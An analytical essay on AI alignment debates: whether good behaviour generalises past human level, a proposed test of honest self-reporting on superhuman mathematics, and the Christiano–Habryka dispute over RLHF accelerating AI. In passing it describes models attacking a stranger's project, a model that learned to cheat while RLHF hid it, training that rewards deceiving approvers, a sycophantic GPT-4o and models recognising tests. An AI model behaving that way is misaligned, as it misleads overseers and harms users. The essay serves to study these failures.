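The failures count against Amodei's claim, at least in its simplest form. Anthropic put more effort into Claude's character than almost any other developer put into its models', and one of its strongest models still attacked a stranger's project. If good behaviour reliably carried over as models grew, such attacks should have become rarer with each generation, without much extra work. OpenAI's experiment supports the claim and is much better controlled than an incident. Together, the failures and the experiment suggest that good behaviour does generalise, often surprisingly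 far, but with gaps that engineers discover only when a model misbehaves.

Amodei could accept all of this. In 2026 he holds that such gaps exist and that careful developers can find and close them. The remedy for the "bad person" problem is a fair example, though an easy one in that the researchers could see the model misbehaving. Developers have to notice each gap before they can close it, so the process would end if a model were better at hiding things than people are at finding them.

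One of Amodei's comparisons also supports Irving's argument. He wrote in September that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because using the models of that time to study alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought today's models were an almost endless source of insight. But if researchers could have learned so little about the models of 2026 by studying those of 2023, it isn't obvious why they should learn much about superintelligence by studying the models of 2026.

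Irving's claim has a weakness too, because it is compatible with any result before the break. Christiano made the same complaint about MIRI. To be useful before the break, the claim has to imply something that researchers can check on existing models.

### How to look for a break

Human level differs by task, as Irving said in 2019, and in mathematics some models have already surpassed specialists. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. Researchers could therefore check one field at a time to see whether good behaviour breaks down once models pass human level.

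A developer would give a series of models, from weak to very strong, the same training in good behaviour, using only tasks that people can judge well. It would then give them mathematics problems ranging from easy to far too hard for any specialist, and ask each model to report whether its proof is complete. The developer would not reward the models for honesty on these problems. A program would check the proofs afterwards, so the researchers would know which reports were false even where no person could tell.

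If Amodei is right, honest reporting should stay level or improve as the models surpass the specialists, whereas if Irving is right, it should fall or become erratic around that point, even if it had been improving until then. OpenAI could also repeat its health experiment on models of several sizes, which would cost less. If the benefit outside health grew with capability, that would support Amodei's view. If it shrank, relying on it would look unwise well before anyone reached superintelligence.

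The strongest models may recognise the test, so researchers would have to alter the models' internal workings to suppress the belief that they are being tested, as Anthropic did, and see whether the results changed. Researchers would also need to know why a model was honest. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cited an agent that earned rewards for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there.

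Their method of giving models contrasting beliefs could help test whether a model's honesty would carry over. Researchers could teach one copy of the model that graders reward frank admissions of failure, and another that graders reward confident claims of success. If both copies remained honest, their honesty would probably not depend on pleasing a grader. If the second copy began to lie, the original model's honesty would be unlikely to last once nobody could grade its work.

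A fall in honesty would be strong evidence against trusting good behaviour to carry over to more capable models, because it would show a failure in a field where people can still detect it. Steady honesty would be weaker evidence for Amodei's view, because a model that is superhuman only at mathematics has little to gain by deceiving anyone, while a system that is superhuman at everything has much more. The result would be more convincing if honesty also held steady in programming, biology and persuasion as models surpassed people in each.

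Such work takes time, and people disagree about how much. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed in a reply to Amodei's November essay. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AI speeds up the safety research.

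## Whether the work sped up AI more than it made it safer

Critics accuse OpenAI's safety researchers of bringing powerful AI closer and so leaving less time to solve alignment, which may need more time than AI companies are likely to allow. They say these researchers helped build language models and make them larger, then developed the training that made them easy to sell.

### Why safety researchers scaled up language models

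The accusation that the work sped up AI is largely true. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Tom Brown, who worked on the 2019 experiments with human feedback, was lead author on the GPT-3 paper. Both men also co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws.

Amodei pushed for speed as well. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that he wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 processors of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen processors was considered a lot. Some of his colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

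In the recorded conversation between Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei called human feedback "the whole reason" for making the models larger. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, said the safety team had also wanted to forecast AI trends, and Amodei agreed.

Amodei has given other reasons too. In 2019 he told Hao that he wanted a model that could discuss human values. This fits what he told his co-founders, and it is better evidence because he said it at the time. But Hao also reports that he urged OpenAI to scale its language model as fast as possible and not release it immediately, so that OpenAI could stay ahead of less careful competitors and use the lead to make the model safe.

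He gave a third account in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said a group at OpenAI strongly believed that models would keep improving with more computation, almost without limit, as he had argued in his "Big Blob of Compute" document. They also strongly believed that scaling alone wouldn't give models the right values, so models would need alignment as well. This account presents alignment as a response to growing models, whereas in the founders' conversation, the models were made larger because alignment research needed better ones.

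All of these motives may have been real, but GPT-3's size counts against Amodei's claim that the safety experiments were "the whole reason" for scaling up. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as Christiano thought debate and amplification would need. The planned experiments explain why the group wanted a model much better than GPT-1, but not why it needed one as large as GPT-3. In Amodei's defence, nobody knew in 2019 how large a model the experiments would need, and Christiano's guess proved far too low.

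### What made ChatGPT popular

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and said they couldn't recall a consumer internet app growing faster.

That same month, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' profits. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was baffled that anyone could write this just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF deserved most of the credit for that success because it was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

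Christiano gave more credit to other causes. ChatGPT could talk directly to ordinary people and was very easy to try, whereas OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers. Its underlying model, GPT-3.5, was also much better than the original GPT-3. Most people hadn't noticed this progress, so they saw several years of it at once. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

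The best available comparison was between two models OpenAI offered to developers. It had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that human reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by RL against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models, so the difference might not have come from RL.

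The comparison is also limited because both models learned from human ratings. It can show what RL added, but not what human judgement contributed. Some people in the discussion used "RLHF" for both kinds of training. Under that definition, a small difference between the two models gives no information about how much RLHF mattered.

Habryka's best argument was that embarrassing remarks had been the main problem with earlier chatbots, and that RLHF gave a company finer control over them than examples could. Christiano thought the main problem had been that their underlying models were much weaker. Another commenter suggested that RLHF might add little to a model's good answers but do more to prevent terrible ones, which could decide whether a company is willing to release the model.

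A few weeks later, Habryka found what looked like a test case in Sydney, the chatbot for Microsoft's search engine Bing, notorious for its hostility to users. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it on examples without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, imitation had produced a product that no company could sell. But Sydney also repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Gwern pointed out another complication, that Sydney read web pages and some users planted text for it to find.

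The effects of RLHF and of a convenient chat window are hard to separate because the public got both at almost the same time. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, to developers only a few days before ChatGPT. A company could separate the effects by training one copy of the old model on good conversations and another with RLHF, then putting both behind the same chat window. It could count how many people returned to each, and how often each wrote something the company would have to apologise for.

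### Whether someone else would have done it

Even if RLHF made ChatGPT possible, the early researchers affected the outcome only to the extent that others would have taken longer to do the same work. Christiano never doubted that someone would use human feedback on language models. He later told Patel that his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration".

Christiano's example was John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Schulman specialised in RL and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have tried RLHF or something equally good.

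Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent example, because he thought Schulman cared about safety too. He said Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at companies that had no connection with Christiano's group. He noted that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to build one between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he excluded it because many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind had used human feedback to train Sparrow by 2022, but Irving worked on it, so it doesn't meet Habryka's condition either. This is fair evidence that the group made RLHF arrive sooner, but it can't show how much sooner, because other companies had less reason to develop a method that OpenAI had already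 published.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mainly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano first called this totally unreasonable. Habryka then explained his calculation:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was perhaps $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft.
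2. Investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and about half of that variation depends on how well products do. A quarter of the total is $50–125 billion.
3. ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product in years, so it could plausibly account for 8–20% of that amount, or $10 billion.

The first step is doubtful. Another commenter calculated that a big technology company spending $50 billion a year on AI would need about 55,000 people working on it, assuming $2 of equipment for every $1 of salary and average pay of $300,000. These companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. The commenter guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion combined. With Habryka's $100 billion for new companies, the total would be $150 billion, and ChatGPT would have to account for more than a quarter of the part that depends on products.

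Christiano had objected that if every important event got this much credit, the credit would add up to far more than total investment. He later accepted that this wasn't a strong objection, because independent effects partly cancel out. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes of $10 billion each would explain it, since 100 × 10² = 100². Credit can also add up to more than the total when causes depend on each other. If a company needed both of its founders, for example, each can be credited with the whole company.

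Christiano was probably happy to accept the $10 billion once he saw how broadly Habryka had defined investment, because it was only 2–5% of the total. He estimated that this much extra investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Similarly, if progress were proportional to spending, 2–5% more spending for a year would save 1 to 2.5 weeks, and diminishing returns would make the saving smaller.

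| Assumption or estimate | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | $10 billion is plausible | about $10 billion |
| Effect of each extra dollar on AGI | about average for AI spending | 3–5 times the average |
| How much later AGI would arrive without ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | small | at least half |

The gap between their estimates comes mainly from the second row. Habryka thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI rather than to ordinary applications. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by his multiplier of three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka then added more time for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He was very unsure of his multiplier, so his range of 8–16 weeks looks more precise than it is.

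These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. If at least half of its effect came from RLHF, Habryka's estimate for RLHF is at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Both men also tried to describe a change in timing as a sum of money. Christiano pointed out that if another product would have attracted the same investors a year later, ChatGPT only brought their investment forward by a year. Neither estimated how long the investment would have been delayed without ChatGPT.

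### Christiano's case that it was worth it

Christiano defended the early work partly as a first step towards debate and other methods of supervision, and partly as practice for researchers in turning alignment ideas into working systems. He argued that if safety researchers avoided everything that made AI useful, they might never learn the engineering they would need later. Trying to slow AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want seemed to him like opposing a simpler tax system so that the public would hate taxes more.

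He also thought slowing down early would gain less time than it seemed to. If companies held back while computers became cheaper and more plentiful, someone could later scale up very quickly, a problem researchers call an overhang. He preferred that training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because people who are already spending heavily have less room to scale up suddenly.

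The overhang argument became more controversial when AI companies used it to justify moving faster. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2023 that reaching AGI sooner would probably make the later stages slower, because there would be less spare computing power. *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions undercut OpenAI’s safety* objected that his efforts to expand the supply of chips worked against this aim by adding to the spare computing power.

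Yudkowsky and Soares attacked the argument more directly in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that racing ahead could still leave an overhang. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might soon find better algorithms and chip designs, and then the same resources could run a thousand such systems. Even without those discoveries, the computers used to train an AI could afterwards run many copies of it. Racing therefore can't be relied on to make the final stage gradual, though it doesn't follow that waiting would be safer.

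According to Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), Christiano was highly uncertain whether speeding up AI would raise or lower the total risk to humanity. He thought faster progress might leave society less prepared but could also help with other threats.

By late 2023 he was more worried about speed. He told Patel that slower AI development would be good on balance, and that the attention ChatGPT brought to AI had probably done more harm than good, though he wasn't sure. That attention had also led governments to start preparing much faster. He guessed that if developers paused for a year, they would later make up half to two-thirds of the lost time by catching up on easy improvements, leaving a delay of four to six months.

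In the same interview he agreed that alignment makes AI more usable for everyone, including dictators, who now depend on large numbers of people to carry out their orders. He said that if extra time were useful only for alignment research, giving up that research to gain time would make no sense. But society also uses the time to write laws and build institutions, so alignment research could do net harm if it sped up AI enough. He still thought the research would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by close to a year.

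How much the early research had to improve safety to justify speeding up AI depends on how much extra time to prepare would reduce the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. Losing four days would then raise it by about 0.02 points, and losing sixteen weeks by about 0.6. On these assumptions, even someone who accepts Habryka's highest estimate for the whole of ChatGPT should approve of the research if it lowered the risk by one point. Someone who thinks RLHF does nothing for the safety of very capable systems should reject it even if it sped up AI by only four days. The disagreement about the safety benefits therefore matters more than the disagreement about how many weeks were lost.

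### Whether RLHF hides problems

Some critics think RLHF makes AI less safe, because it removes the visible signs of a problem without fixing the problem. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes the complaint that training favours whatever gets a person to press the "approve" button, "even if that means deceiving you". A company may then stop looking for worse problems because its model looks well behaved.

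Christiano agreed that RLHF can't remove bad behaviour that looks fine. But researchers can still study a model trained without RLHF, or train one with a deliberately weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results. He thought RLHF made serious failures easier to study, because it gives a model an incentive to mislead its supervisors, the failure researchers most need to understand.

He also doubted that visible faults would push companies to find deeper solutions. Without RLHF, he expected them to try many other quick fixes first. If RLHF was the easiest fix, they would eventually adopt it anyway.

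Anthropic's November 2025 experiment with a model that learned to cheat supports both sides. RLHF hid the problem in conversations, as the critics had feared, but the researchers found it by also testing the model as an agent. Christiano's reply works only if someone runs the right tests, and OpenAI had no tests for sycophancy when it decided to release its flattering version of GPT-4o.

### The stronger objection

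In the exchange with Habryka, Christiano conceded that the main argument for a negative impact was that safety-minded people had helped train language models at all, which he considered more serious than anything to do with RLHF. Neither he nor Habryka estimated how many weeks or months this had sped up AI, so their best-known figures cover only the smaller part of the accusation.

GPT-3's influence on other companies is partly documented. Hao reports that after Irving moved to DeepMind in October 2019, he circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI that argued for larger language models, and that GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them. Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, wanted to pool the company's computers to train one giant model.

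What these companies would have done without GPT-3 is a matter of judgement. Hao argues that no other company invested in scaling without reservation until ChatGPT appeared, and that Google's leaders turned Dean down until then. But Google announced PaLM, a language model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3, in April 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT. Google was therefore willing to train very large models before it had a rival product to worry about, though it had already seen GPT-3.

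GPT-3 also depended on work by people other than the safety researchers. Google's researchers invented the transformer, Radford developed GPT, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was keen to scale it up. If Amodei's group had refused to take part, OpenAI might have continued more slowly with other people. It might also have had less to show Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 after OpenAI demonstrated an improved GPT-2 to Bill Gates. A delay at that stage could have been much longer than the few weeks Christiano and Habryka argued about.

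In 2026, Amodei held that even the models of 2023 were too primitive for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. If he is right, experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-3 were a weak reason to hurry, though the time lost by hurrying was also worth less to alignment researchers than it would be now. Governments could still have used the extra time to prepare.

OpenAI's internal documents from 2019 and 2020 could reduce some of this uncertainty by showing which reasons Amodei gave for GPT-3 before he knew how it would turn out. Google's budgets and plans from before June 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers, could show whether Google already intended to train a model of that size. The safety researchers probably brought large language models forward by months if Google had such plans, and possibly by years if it didn't.
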